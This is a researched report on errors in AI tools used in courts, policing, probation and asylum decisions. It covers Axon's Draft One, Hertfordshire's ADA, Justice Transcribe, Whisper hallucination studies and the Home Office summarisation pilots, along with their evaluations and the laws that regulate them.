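The largest collection of known incidents is Charlotin's online database, *AI Hallucination Cases*. It records decisions from around the world in which a court or tribunal found or implied that someone had relied on AI-generated falsehoods, along with a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database listed 979 cases in late January 2026 and 2,184 by 10 October, growing by an average of nearly five cases a day.

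People without lawyers account for more than half of the American cases. *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (Pfefferkorn, 2025) found that 160 of the American entries downloaded on 9 October 2025 involved self-represented people and 114 involved lawyers or their staff. The split was similar in the 50 most recent worldwide entries in the January 2026 version, where 30 involved self-represented people and 18 involved lawyers. The other two involved a judge in India and the prosecutors in *Kjoller*.

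Pfefferkorn also found that about half of the 129 firms and government offices involved were solo practices, and another 40% were firms with two to 25 lawyers. Butler Snow was one of only 11 larger firms. Only 34 of the cases identified the AI tool. ChatGPT appeared in 18 of these, Westlaw's tools in six and Lexis's in three.

None of these numbers is an error rate. Roughly, the number of decisions in the database depends on three quantities:

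listed decisions = filings written with AI × share containing a serious falsehood × share of those that a court notices and writes about

The database gives only the number on the left, the count of listed decisions. A count of 1,000 could come from a million filings if 1% contained a serious falsehood and courts addressed 10% of those in written decisions. The same count could come from 100,000 filings with twice the error rate, 2%, if courts addressed half of those containing a serious falsehood.

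The rapid growth in 2026 is therefore hard to interpret. Lawyers and litigants may be using AI more, judges may be checking more carefully, or more readers may be sending decisions to Charlotin. The count could rise even while models become more accurate, or fall if the remaining errors became harder to spot.

Determining whether lawyers or self-represented people make more errors per filing would also require knowing how many AI-assisted documents each group submits. Large firms may appear rarely because they check their work better, or because small firms and solo practices make up much of the American legal profession. ChatGPT's large share may reflect its popularity more than its accuracy.

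Entries also differ in how much error they represent. The entry for *Kjoller* records one decision, the Supreme Court's order of January 2026, although Nevada County's prosecutors had filed six faulty briefs in four cases. The office says its audit also found citation errors in other briefs, which Kjoller's lawyers have not seen.

Most of the listed errors concern case law, and these are also the easiest to check. False accounts of evidence are probably undercounted more, because a court has to compare them with a record that few people have read. If a defendant pleads guilty after their lawyer relies on a false summary of the evidence, there may be no written decision to count.

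## Police reports and witness statements drafted by AI

Police usually write the first version of events in a criminal case, so a false account of the evidence can enter the case long before a lawyer drafts a brief. In April 2024 Axon, the largest maker of police body cameras, introduced Draft One, which drafts a report from the audio recorded by an officer's camera. The system was in pilot use at 326 police agencies by 2025, according to *Auto-Drafting Police Reports from Noisy ASR Outputs* (Kulkarni, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a paper written mostly by Axon engineers.

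### From body-camera audio to a signed report

After an incident, automatic speech recognition (ASR) software transcribes the camera's audio. The officer enters the type of incident, its seriousness and whether there was an arrest. A version of ChatGPT then uses the transcript and Axon's instructions to draft a narrative in the officer's voice.

Accounts differ on whether the model receives the officer's entries as well as the transcript. Kulkarni and colleagues state that it drafts from the transcript alone. Adams, Barter and colleagues (2024), in *No Man's Hand*, describe the draft as drawing on both. A model given the officer's selection of "assault" might describe an ambiguous scuffle as an assault.

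When the transcript lacks a detail, the model leaves a bracketed prompt. In a sample draft in Axon's *Study Overview*, a driver stopped for speeding near a school admits the offence. The draft still contains the prompt "[INSERT method of speed determination]", so the officer has to supply the fact that justified the stop.

Kulkarni and colleagues explain that officers must edit every prompt before they can continue, and must then sign with their full name. Axon also offers departments optional safeguards, such as planting errors for the officer to find. But the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out in a July 2025 investigation that officers can edit a prompt by just deleting it. Axon had also told one Colorado police department about a bug that let officers get around the safeguards at least three times.

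### What a microphone misses

Draft One doesn't process the video, so trainers tell officers to describe aloud what the audio won't capture, such as a nod, a bruise or a hand moving towards a pocket. Ian Adams, the criminologist who led the New Hampshire research described below, argues in RTI International's podcast *Just Letting AI Write Your Reports* that a transcript can never yield a complete police report, because the report should record what the officer perceived.

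A report drafted from audio can also be one-sided. The US Justice Department's COPS Office (2025) describes an Oklahoma City incident involving a victim who spoke English and another person who did not. The AI-generated report included the victim's words but none of the other person's.

In Heber City, Utah, a camera picked up dialogue from the film *The Princess and the Frog*, and the AI-drafted report stated that an officer had turned into a frog, according to Particle.news' *Utah Police Press On With AI Report Trials After 'Frog' Gaffe*. Any reader would catch that error, but it would be harder to spot a threat from a television drama, or a suspect's "yeah" that meant "I'm listening" but reads like a confession. Kulkarni and colleagues acknowledge that background noise and overlapping voices can lead speech recognition software to assign words to the wrong speaker.

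### The case for the software

Many officers like these tools. Fortune (2024) reported on an Oklahoma City sergeant who normally spent 30 to 45 minutes writing a report and received a draft in eight seconds. He called it "100% accurate". It included a colleague's remark about the colour of the suspects' car, which he did not remember hearing. Working from a recording has the advantage of capturing details that officers forget.

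Stephen Redfearn, the police chief in Boulder, Colorado, told the COPS Office that Draft One had substantially cut writing time and probably improved the reports. His department began using it for minor incidents in January 2024 and extended it to all incidents, including a sexual assault case, after prosecutors praised the reports. Redfearn planned monthly audits comparing reports with the footage. If Boulder published how many reports it checked and how many errors it found, the audits could supply the error rate missing from the debate.

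Oklahoma City was more cautious and, on advice from prosecutors, used Draft One only for minor incidents that did not lead to an arrest. When its officers compared AI drafts with their own reports before the launch, about half the drafts needed no changes and the rest lacked some information. One of its detectives defended the tool by saying that everything in an AI-generated report "was heard", but that does not rule out errors like the one in Heber City, where the audio included dialogue from a film.

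### Whether Draft One saves time

Axon's publicity quoted an officer whose agency had cut report-writing time by 82%. Adams and colleagues tested Draft One's effect on writing speed in Manchester, New Hampshire, in spring 2024. They randomly assigned 42 patrol officers to use it and 43 to write as usual, then measured the time from opening to submitting each of 755 reports.

They found no statistically significant saving, but the estimate for all reports is very imprecise because a few reports stayed open for an extremely long time. The 95% intervals below are calculated from the published standard errors.

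| Reports included | Average without AI | Estimated change with AI | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 755 | 111 minutes | −30 minutes | −107 to +48 |
| Under four hours (732) | 51 minutes | +2 minutes | −6 to +10 |
| Under one hour (496) | 30 minutes | +0.4 minutes | −3 to +4 |

The first row alone can't rule out the 82% claim, which would mean a saving of 91 minutes. The other rows can, at least for ordinary reports. An analysis of all 755 reports on a logarithmic scale, which reduces the influence of the longest ones, also rules it out and puts the effect between 20% faster and 20% slower.

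Adams and colleagues suggest that officers already used templates for common incidents, and that much of the work is entering details of people and property, which Draft One doesn't do. Boehme, Adams and colleagues (2025) surveyed the officers afterwards for *Writing at the speed of hype*, and about half of those who had used the software believed it had saved them time. That is a reason to distrust figures based on users' impressions, including the 22 minutes per report that Kulkarni and colleagues give.

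Adams told RTI International that Manchester decided not to buy Draft One, which would have cost about 11% of the police budget left after payroll. The trial covered one department and a 2024 version of the software. Adams warned KQED against giving the trial too much weight.

### Whether the reports are less accurate

In a second study, Adams and his co-authors showed 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 police supervisors, who had an average of 22 years' experience in approving reports. The supervisors gave 354 ratings without knowing which reports involved AI. According to the ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, officers had used Draft One for 20 of the 80 reports.

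The supervisors rated the AI-assisted reports lower on accuracy (*p* = 0.038). Adams told the ACLU that the difference would move a report from about the 50th to the 36th percentile. Overall quality did not differ reliably between the two groups. The supervisors approved about 22% of the reports in each group, and they guessed which ones involved AI no more accurately than chance.

Davis Vanguard's *ACLU Study Reveals AI Police Reports Undermine Accuracy* (2026) overstates the evidence, and the study wasn't the ACLU's. The study's abstract describes supervisors reading reports and doesn't mention footage. A supervisor with only the text can notice a contradiction, a gap or an unlikely sequence of events, but can't tell that a man described as wearing a red jacket was wearing a blue one. The study therefore measured how accurate the reports seemed, and a well-written report could seem accurate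 even if it contained invented details.

The statistical evidence is also fairly weak. The researchers compared six measures of quality, and only accuracy stood out, with a *p*-value of 0.038. If AI made no difference to any of the six and they were independent, there would still be about a 21% chance of at least one *p*-value that low. A standard correction for six comparisons would raise the *p*-value for accuracy to about 0.23.

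The AI-assisted reports scored lower on all six measures. This would happen by chance only about 3% of the time if the measures were independent, but the measures probably aren't independent, because a supervisor who dislikes a report is likely to mark it down on everything.

Axon's evidence that Draft One improves report quality has the same weakness. In the company's double-blind study, 24 outside experts rated 59 ordinary narratives and 59 written with Draft One on completeness, neutrality, objectivity, terminology and coherence. The Draft One narratives scored higher on terminology (4.20 against 3.97 out of 5, *p* = 0.033) and coherence (4.05 against 3.75, *p* = 0.019). Neither difference would remain statistically significant after a standard correction for five comparisons. Axon also concluded that its calibration "ensures that the generated narratives remain factual and reliable",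 but none of the five measures tested this.

Axon (2024) also reported studies that found no statistically significant difference between races in the number of mistakes or omissions. This finding doesn't show how many mistakes there were.

Neither rating study supports the claim that Draft One makes reports more accurate, and the independent one gives some reason to suspect that it makes them less accurate. Testing this would mean checking each report against the recording and counting the errors, for officers with and without the software. No one appears to have published such a comparison.

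### Hertfordshire's witness statements

Hertfordshire Constabulary trialled a tool called ADA with victims of domestic abuse. ADA writes each statement in the first person, as the victim, who then signs it. Invented details are especially dangerous here because a defence lawyer can later question the victim about words she never used.

The fullest account is by Walley and Glasspoole-Bird (2025), in *An Evaluation of the Pilot Application of Artificial Intelligence to Witness Statement*. Besides the woman of average height mentioned earlier, the developers' error log contained:

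- a man with "a known history of violence", which no one had mentioned in the interview
- a threat timed at about 18:00, when the witness had given no time
- clear weather and an unobstructed view of two people outside a house, also invented

The last of these could do the most damage. A clear view makes an identification more convincing, so the software had baselessly strengthened the evidence against someone.

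Walley and Glasspoole-Bird also compared statements written by officers with ADA's versions of the same interviews. In one pair, the officer wrote that the man knocked the phone out of the victim's hand during an emergency call, but ADA wrote that he took the phone and disconnected the call. The officer gave the date of an assault as Sunday 18 February 2024, while ADA wrote "a Sunday morning". An officer would have to check the recording to find out which account of the phone was right, and might not do so if in a hurry.

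ADA also did not always keep to the witness's own words, as a witness statement should. In one case it used "insidious", a word the officer knew the victim had not used. Across 14 AI-written and eight human-written statements, ADA made fewer than half as many grammatical errors, but its text was harder to read.

Readers can't calculate a hallucination rate from this, because the evaluation doesn't give the number of statements the error log covers. The project was also on hold at the time, so the researchers could examine only test transcripts and a few closed cases. They found that the developers had removed many of the early hallucinations. The researchers considered subtle errors and omissions the biggest remaining risk.

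DESIblitz reports a claim that ADA would save officers an hour a day. In the evaluation, ADA produced a draft in two or three minutes, but the average incident took 18.5 minutes longer. Incidents that led to an investigation, where ADA had the most to write, took about 54 minutes longer, and other calls took about 14 minutes longer. The average is close to the lower figure because few calls lead to a statement.

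These figures come from a small number of incidents, handled by officers still learning to use the tool. Experiences varied widely. An officer with dyslexia reported "huge" time savings and found it easier to build rapport with victims, while officers who already wrote good statements gained less.

The evaluation covers only version 1. A second version was ready for trials in March 2025, but The Open University's project page lists no evaluation of it. Other forces in England and Wales have since begun using commercial AI tools to turn officer interviews into court statements. Police.AI, the national centre for AI in policing, told some of these forces to stop until they had completed proper assessments, according to VinciWorks' *Police told to hit pause on AI-generated court statements*.

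### Adding the picture

Software that also analyses the video could fill some of the gaps that audio leaves. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested four such systems on 118 minutes of footage from 27 public recordings by British police body cameras. Each system had to list events, such as a handcuffing or the use of a Taser, transcribe the speech, and label each utterance as coming from an officer, a member of the public or someone else.

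| System | Word error rate | Utterances with wrong or missing speaker | Events the footage did not support |
|---|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own | 5.7% | 27.7% | 13.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7.9% | 30.8% | 14.2% |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 12.5% | 36.2% | 21.7% |
| Nemotron 3 Nano Omni | 13.7% | 47.6% | 29.5% |

The first two columns show that a system with a low word error rate can still make many errors about who is speaking. The best system got about 94% of the words right, but for more than a quarter of the utterances it failed to identify the right kind of speaker. In a police record, such an error could attribute an officer's suggestion to the suspect and make it look like an admission.

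The last column includes fabrications, events that the footage only partly supported, uncertain cases and duplicates. Another AI model made these judgements. When people checked 100 of them, they agreed with 96, but the model had accepted one of the 25 events that people considered unsupported.

The recordings were also unusually hard. News outlets had published 24 of the 27, so severe and high-profile incidents were over-represented, and all the systems did worst when there was shouting or crowd noise. The percentages can't be applied to routine police work, to Draft One or to newer models. Still, given these results, adding video alone is unlikely to solve the problem. Mustafa and Husain conclude that someone would have to check every output against the footage before it entered a record.

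### The missing drafts

EFF found that Axon built Draft One to discard the AI's draft once an officer had copied the text into the department's records system and closed the window. An Axon product manager explained that the company didn't want to "create more disclosure headaches" for its customers and for prosecutors. The activity log showed that an officer had requested a draft and signed the acknowledgement, but not which words came from the software.

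Axon, quoted in Ars Technica's *Cops’ favorite AI tool automatically deletes evidence of when AI was used*, defends not saving drafts by saying that police have long kept only the final, approved report. EFF replies that a Draft One report, unlike one typed by an officer, has two authors, so an officer accused of lying could blame the software.

Even without the AI drafts, an auditor can compare a signed report with the footage and count the errors that remain, if the department can find its AI-assisted reports. Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF they could not find theirs. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, found more than 3,000 from about four months because it required a disclosure that staff could search for.

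Without the draft, though, no one can measure how often the software makes mistakes or how many of them officers catch. Suppose an audit of 100 signed reports finds two errors. The drafts might have contained four errors, of which officers caught half, or 40, of which they caught 95%. In the first case, the tool is fairly accurate but the officers are careless. In the second, the tool is unreliable, and officers could let many more errors through on a busy night. The only other evidence is the officer's memory, which reading the draft may have changed.

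In England and Wales, by contrast, Walley and Glasspoole-Bird expect each case that uses ADA to produce at least three extra documents, because police have to disclose the existence of the original transcript and any amended versions. Axon wanted to spare its customers this burden, but disclosure also lets the defence see what changed.

### A prosecutors' ban and two state laws

The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept any police narrative written with the help of AI. The office said in a memo that it was concerned about some of the products on the market but hoped such reports would soon become reliable. The policy was still in place when EFF described it in July 2025. Such a ban depends on officers admitting that they used AI, since experienced supervisors could not tell from the text.

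California chose to require disclosure through SB 524, which became final on 10 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *CA SB524* (2025), and took effect at the start of 2026. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, according to a state Senate analysis (California Legislature, 2025), and organisations representing police chiefs and officers opposed it.

The law requires every police agency to have a policy on AI-written reports. Under that policy, a report must name each AI program used, on every page or in the body of the text, and state that AI wrote it fully or in part. An officer must review the report, verify the facts and sign it. According to PolicyRisk, the agency must keep the first AI draft for as long as it keeps the final report. According to LegiPlex, the agency must also keep a record of who used AI to create the report and which recordings the software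 used.

EFF had warned that Draft One, as it was then designed, could not comply with the rule on keeping drafts. The law also provides that a draft is not the officer's statement, so officers do not have to answer for words they rejected, but the draft can still be compared with the signed report.

Utah's law, SB 180, also dates from 2025, although EFF was still describing it as a bill that July. It requires AI-generated reports to carry a disclaimer and the author to certify that they have checked them for accuracy. It doesn't require agencies to keep the draft, so a defence lawyer can't see what the AI originally wrote, even if the report discloses that AI was used.

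Adams told RTI International that California's law should also have covered the vendor's instructions to the model, which shape every report but which neither the officer nor the police department can see. Keeping the drafts produces an error rate only if someone compares them with the recordings. About three quarters of American police agencies have fewer than 25 officers and little technical expertise, which helps explain why the Federation of American Scientists wants the federal government to evaluate these tools.

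## Recorded probation meetings transcribed and summarised by AI

A probation file grows with every meeting, sometimes for years, and in England and Wales software now drafts many of the notes. Justice Transcribe, which the Ministry of Justice developed for the Probation Service, records meetings between officers and the people they supervise. It uses automatic speech recognition (ASR) to transcribe each recording, then condenses the transcript into a structured note. The ministry's *AI Action Plan Explorer*, a public list of its AI projects, describes these stages but doesn't name the models used.

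### How a note can affect someone's liberty

Officers look up a person's history in nDelius, the Probation Service's case management system. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues explain that its AI search function finds case notes similar in meaning to the search terms, even if the wording differs. An officer searching a file for signs of drinking could therefore find a false note from months earlier and have no reason to doubt it.

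Notes can also affect how a person's risk is assessed. The Offender Assessment System (OASys), which the service has used since 2002 and planned to replace during 2026, combines statistical scores with officers' judgements about risk factors. OASys isn't an AI system, but those judgements depend partly on the file. A false note could lead to stricter supervision or look like evidence that someone broke a condition of release, which can send them back to prison. An omission can be just as serious. If the summary leaves out a threat against a former partner, the next officer may not know that she is in danger.

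The ministry is also piloting AI note-taking in the interviews that probation staff conduct for pre-sentence reports. Staff review and refine the draft notes, which are one of several inputs to the report. An error they miss could affect the defendant's sentence.

### Usage figures but no error rate

The UK justice ministry first piloted AI transcription in probation services across Kent, Surrey, Sussex and Wales. In October 2025 it planned to equip a thousand officers with Justice Transcribe, according to *UK justice ministry to implement AI-powered transcription tool for offender conversations* (So, 2025). *England: AI transcription tool saves probation officers time* (Scottish Legal News, 2026) reports that all probation officers received it in February and March 2026.

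The totals below come from the Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026), a series of short releases, and from the ministry's project list. The totals are rounded minimums, and the daily averages are calculated from them.

| Period ending | Meetings summarised since 7 October 2025 | Average per day since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| 12 February 2026 | 150,000 | 1,200 |
| 2 June 2026 | 800,000 | 5,900 |
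| 29 July 2026 | 1.2 million | 7,000 |
| 14 September 2026 | 1.5 million | 6,400 |

The June and August releases and the project list give no error rate for the transcripts or the summaries. Even a low rate would matter at this scale. If one summary in 1,000 contained a serious falsehood, 1,500 out of 1.5 million would.

The releases estimate time saved by assuming a saving of ten minutes per meeting, which gives 200,000 hours for 1.2 million meetings. In its August release, the Ministry of Justice calls this total illustrative and says it doesn't account for differences in summary quality, among other things. The ministry's *Building a faster, fairer, and more accessible system with AI* omits that caution. It reports that trials saved 25,000 hours over 150,000 meetings, which is exactly ten minutes per meeting. The forecast of 450,000 hours a year, which the press has repeated, also comes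 from modelling.

By 2 June, users of the tool had submitted more than 63,000 reviews through the app, averaging 4.7 stars out of 5, according to the Ministry of Justice. The reviews were voluntary, and the ministry warns against treating them as representative. They also measure satisfaction rather than accuracy. An officer who has just left a meeting may well notice an obvious fabrication, but is less likely to notice a missing sentence or one changed word.

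Under the government's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, public bodies publish descriptions of how their algorithmic tools work and how they use them. The ministry's project list marks the record for Justice Transcribe as "in progress", although more than 12,000 officers already had the tool. The National Audit Office's October 2026 case study, *Productivity improvement*, covers the ministry's testing and evaluation methods, but its subject is productivity. Scottish Legal News' account of the case study mentions staff reports of better records but no measured error rate.

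The ministry has been similarly vague about Judicial Transcribe, a related tool for tribunals. According to Parallel Parliament's *Criminal Proceedings* (2026), an MP asked in January 2026 how the ministry had assessed AI transcripts in criminal proceedings. The justice minister Sarah Sackman replied that testing in the immigration and asylum tribunal had "evidenced strong accuracy", but gave no figure. She promised that any expansion would include ways to identify, challenge and correct errors. By September, the tribunal was using Judicial Transcribe nationally, and the tool's transparency record was also still in progress.

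The ministry announced a study of whether Justice Transcribe could produce Crown Court transcripts to the required accuracy standards at lower cost. A similar study of probation notes would have to check the summaries as well as the transcripts.

### How a pause can become a false note

Both transcription and summarising can introduce errors, and a summary can disguise an error in the transcript. Suppose Daniel Reed, the invented suspect from the pub fight, is now out of prison on condition that he doesn't drink or contact Peter Lunn. He and his probation officer discuss both conditions at a meeting.

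| What happens at the meeting | Transcript | Case note |
|---|---|---|
| Reed says, "I wasn't drinking on Saturday." | "I was drinking on Saturday." | Reed disclosed drinking at the weekend. |
| Reed is silent while he looks for a letter. | "I'll see him again next week." | Reed plans to see Lunn next week. |

The first error is a mishearing and the second is a fabrication. A reader of the transcript might notice that the sentence about next week doesn't fit the sentences around it. The summary hides this by adding Lunn's name and a plausible context. Both notes match the transcript, so software that compared them with it would find no problem with the first and might accept the second. Someone has to check the recording to find the errors.

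The second stage can also repair mistakes, for example by ignoring an obviously irrelevant sentence. But Ellen Lefley of the legal charity JUSTICE warns that using LLMs to fill gaps in poor audio makes fabrication more likely, as well as making the text more plausible. She says some tools carry this risk "as a design choice", according to Legal Futures' *Family justice “at risk from AI transcription tools”* (2026).

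### Speech that nobody spoke

*Careless Whisper* (Koenecke, Choi and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of this problem, tested OpenAI's speech recognition model Whisper in April and May 2023. It used 13,140 clips from interviews with 437 people, some of whom had aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. The clips lasted ten seconds on average, and each contained about one sentence.

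The researchers ran every clip through Whisper twice. They looked for transcripts that differed between the two runs and were longer than what the person had said, then checked these by hand. They confirmed hallucinations in 187 clips, or 1.4%. Some clips produced a hallucination in only one of the two runs, so the rate per transcription was slightly lower, at 312 out of about 26,300 (1.2%). Both figures are minimums, because the method misses hallucinations that were the same in both runs.

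Of the 312 transcriptions, 38% contained at least one of these harms:

- violence, sexual innuendo or stereotypes (19%)
- invented names, relationships or health conditions (13%)
- false authority, such as a made-up web link or a video presenter's sign-off (8%)

When one speaker described a boy who was going to take an umbrella, Whisper added several sentences, including the claim that "he killed a number of people". When another described being taken care of by three men, it added that the speaker was "able to command the inmates". It also added "Thank you for watching!" to the end of a sentence about Cinderella dancing with the prince, which is a less dangerous error.

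A hallucination rate of about 1% per clip could still affect most meetings. A 30-minute meeting contains 180 ten-second stretches. If each stretch independently had a 1.4% chance of containing a hallucination, 92% of meetings would contain at least one. This calculation only illustrates the effect of length, because real errors cluster and software may handle a continuous recording differently from short clips.

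Hallucinations were more common in clips with a larger share of time without speech, and such gaps are typical of people with aphasia. Probation meetings can also include long silences, especially when someone is distressed or reluctant to answer. Fortune (2024) reported that developers had noticed invented text around pauses, background noise and music, and that OpenAI advised against using Whisper in "decision-making contexts".

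These figures are now out of date, and even at the time they didn't apply to all ASR software. *Don't Whisper it*, in The Freelance, points out that the researchers found no evidence of hallucinations in smaller tests of competing services. The ministry's public descriptions don't name the ASR model in Justice Transcribe, so outsiders can't tell which of these results is the better guide to it.

More recent studies measure invented text directly by giving the software audio that contains no speech. Word error rate can't be used here because it divides the number of errors by the number of words spoken, which is zero. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) explains that any text produced in such a test is a hallucination. It cites a finding from *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) that Whisper large-v3,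 a later version, produced text for 40.3% of the recordings.

*Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reports a hallucination rate of 86.88% for the same model on a different set of recordings, so the result depends heavily on the test. Adjusting the model's internal signals cut the rate to 27.33%, with only a small loss of accuracy on real speech.

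Other speech recognition models also produce text when nobody is speaking. In *Whisper-Aware LLM* (2026), a study of whispered speech, four models did this for 25% to 36% of files that contained only noise, compared with 4.5% for the researchers' own system. These rates don't apply directly to probation meetings, which are mostly speech, but they show that developers can greatly reduce the problem and that buyers have to test for it separately.

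*How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination* (2026) notes that Whisper is still widely used, and that developers have trained other speech recognition models on its transcripts, which may pass on its faults.

### Accents, poor audio and plausible mistakes

Ordinary mishearings are far more common than invented sentences, and some are just as hard to spot. *Automatic transcription in policing contexts* tested CrisperWhisper, a version of Whisper, on Punjabi English speakers from Bradford and Leicester and found a word error rate of 10.3%. About 60% of the errors replaced one word with another, and 32.4% of these replacements changed the meaning considerably but still made sense in context.

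Multiplying the three figures gives a rate for the most dangerous mistakes:

0.103 × 0.60 × 0.324 ≈ 0.02

That is about one word in 50. In nearly two thirds of these cases, the wrong word also sounded like the right one, so even a checker who replayed the recording might miss it. The recordings were research interviews, not police or probation interviews. Each file contained only one speaker, so the software didn't have to handle interruptions or identify who was talking. Mustafa and Husain's test on body-camera footage suggests that handling several speakers is a serious problem too.

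Ireland's Courts Service reported a much lower word error rate, 2.2%, on recordings of its own hearings. It tested a €170,000 system on audio from courthouses around the country, partly to see how it handled regional accents. Staff checked more than 30,000 words by hand and found 585 errors, according to TheStory.ie's *Courts Service tested €170,000 AI transcription system* (2026). That works out to 1.95%, so the reported 2.2% may be an average of the rates for separate recordings. Poor audio caused more trouble than accents did.

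The Irish figure doesn't show how many errors changed the meaning, but the service had a measured error rate before it began a small live pilot. It also gave the tool a more limited role than writing probation summaries, which become part of the record. Judges and staff will use it to find passages in long recordings, and should check the original audio before relying on the text.

### False notes in social work

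The closest evidence from everyday use comes from social work, where staff also record sensitive conversations and write notes that affect people's lives. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, published *Scribe and prejudice?* in February 2026. It interviewed 39 social workers and managers in 17 local authorities in England and Scotland from spring to autumn 2025, according to CASCAIDr (2026).

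Legal Futures reports that one AI-generated summary wrongly recorded that a person had expressed suicidal thoughts. CARE (2026) adds that the tools could put "gibberish" into care records. A false report of suicidal thoughts is harder to notice than gibberish because it reads like an ordinary, important note, and in a probation file it could change how officers assess someone's risk.

*Scribe and Prejudice*, the Probation Institute's short notice about the study, finds "many resonances with probation". It quotes the researchers' finding that some social workers had seen errors that could lead directly to harm, while others were less aware of the risks. Checking was therefore inconsistent. Requiring staff to review every note would not guarantee that they all check equally carefully.

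The interviews can't show how often such errors occur, because nobody counted the summaries that these social workers had produced or compared a sample with the recordings. Interviewees could describe only the errors that they or their colleagues had noticed. The products may also have changed since 2025.

Government Technology's *AI transcription in social work saving time* reports that the councils' own evaluations focused on efficiency rather than the effects on people receiving care. The study called current approaches to evaluation and ethics "limited and light-touch", according to Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks*.

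Some errors would show up only when many summaries are compared, because each one might look reasonable by itself. A study led by Sam Rickman, a researcher at the LSE, found that AI tools for summarising case notes could play down women's health problems compared with men's. Words such as "disabled" and "complex" appeared significantly more often in summaries about men, and the tools were more likely to omit similar needs from summaries about women.

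Anyone who disputes a note needs the recording, and some transcription tools delete it within 30 days as standard. Lefley gives the example of a parent who denies having mentioned suicide. Without the audio, a family court can't establish who is right. A dishonest parent could also dismiss an accurate note as an AI error. In their joint procedure, police and prosecutors in England and Wales stress the importance of keeping the original audio when AI transcribes it. The Ministry of Justice doesn't say in its releases on Justice Transcribe how long it keeps recordings of probation meetings.

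### The case for the tool

In March 2025 the Probation Service had the equivalent of 5,636 full-time probation officers, 1,479 short of its target, according to the National Audit Office. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues expect the pressure on staff to grow, because the Sentencing Act 2026 increases the use of sentences in the community. If officers have to choose between writing notes and seeing the people they supervise, an AI tool that makes some mistakes may still make supervision safer.

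Handwritten notes are also imperfect. An officer who writes during a meeting has to decide what matters as it happens, and one who writes afterwards relies on memory. Neither leaves a transcript to consult later. One probation services officer told the ministry that the tool finally gave them time "to actually look at the person in front of me". A recording, if the service keeps it, could also protect a supervised person against an officer's false note.

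McClory-Tiarks and colleagues are less sure that the tool improves the relationship. They suggest that taking notes by hand may be part of how some officers engage with people, and that checking AI output can add to the workload. The time saved therefore depends on how thoroughly officers check the output. Replaying a 30-minute meeting takes 30 minutes, three times the assumed saving. An officer who only checks the note against memory will keep most of the saving but catch fewer errors.

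As with police reports, finding out whether AI notes are better than the old ones would require counting the errors probation officers make with and without the tool. The ministry's figures include no such human baseline, so no one can use them to show whether Justice Transcribe has made records more or less accurate.

### Prisons and parole boards

The ministry is exploring the use of Justice Transcribe in prisons. It already has another AI tool, Laurium, which extracts structured information from written case notes for analysts and policymakers. Since September 2025 they have used it to study subjects such as prison safety, drug recovery wings and children held on remand. Its output informs policy, so one error is unlikely to affect a particular prisoner directly. But if false details in AI-written notes follow a pattern, statistics produced with a tool like Laurium could reproduce it.

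A more immediate risk comes from Fred, a chatbot that answers questions from people on probation about appointments, unpaid work and licence conditions (the rules they must follow after release). A wrong answer about an appointment could cause someone to miss it. The ministry is piloting Fred in London, Norfolk and North Kent and reports very positive early feedback, but its project list gives no error rate. Fred's transparency record is also in progress.

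American prisons have used speech recognition to monitor prisoners' phone calls. Koenecke and colleagues warn that a hallucination could attribute words to a prisoner that the prisoner never said, but they don't report a case of this happening. Recidiviz, a US nonprofit that builds software for prison and probation agencies, grades AI outputs as good, partial or bad before each stage of a product release.

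There appears to be no published error rate for AI-written text in parole board files, in Britain or elsewhere. A parole board may consider a case years after the meetings described in its file. If a disputed note came from a recording that the software deleted after 30 days, the board would have only the note and the prisoner's denial.

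## Asylum interviews summarised by AI at the UK Home Office

An asylum claim depends heavily on how officials record the applicant's interview. The UK Home Office, which decides these claims, now uses AI to summarise the interviews. Its specialists judged 9% of the summaries faulty in pilots in 2024. After the national rollout in April 2026, 22% of a small sample failed a first check. The Ministry of Justice has not published a comparable figure for its probation tool.

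### Where the two tools enter a claim

To gain refugee status, a person must have a well-founded fear of persecution because of a characteristic such as religion or political opinion. *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process* (2026), written by three barristers for the digital rights organisation Open Rights Group, explains that the caseworker decides this in two steps. They first decide whether the applicant more likely than not has the characteristic and the fear they describe. They then decide whether there is a reasonable likelihood of persecution if the applicant returns.

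The main evidence for the first step is an interview, whose transcript can exceed 50 pages. The caseworker who decides the claim may not have conducted the interview. The Asylum Case Summarisation tool uses an LLM to condense the transcript.

The second step also depends on conditions in the applicant's country. The Asylum Policy Search tool is a chat-based assistant that searches the Home Office's country notes and writes an answer. Caseworkers use it before the interview and when they write the decision. Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions*, published in October 2026, says both tools use GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

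An applicant can usually appeal against a refusal to a tribunal. If that fails, they may face removal to the country they fled.

Omissions are especially dangerous because a single detail can decide the second step. Suppose an applicant describes an arrest early in her interview, then mentions halfway through that police came looking for her after she left the country. A summary that included only the arrest would contain no false statement, but it would leave out the best evidence that she is still in danger. The legal opinion cites research showing that LLMs can struggle with information in the middle of a long text and with points that a speaker only implies.

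The transcripts may soon be another source of error. The Home Office is gradually introducing software to transcribe interviews, and Open Rights Group knows of no published accuracy figures for it.

### The 2024 pilots

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares caseworkers who had each tool with those who did not. Each pilot took place in two decision-making units, which the Home Office chose because they were available.

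| | Summarising tool | Policy search tool |
|---|---|---|
| Dates in 2024 | May–June, September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15, then 15 | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Survey replies analysed | 26 | 39 |
| Estimated time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |

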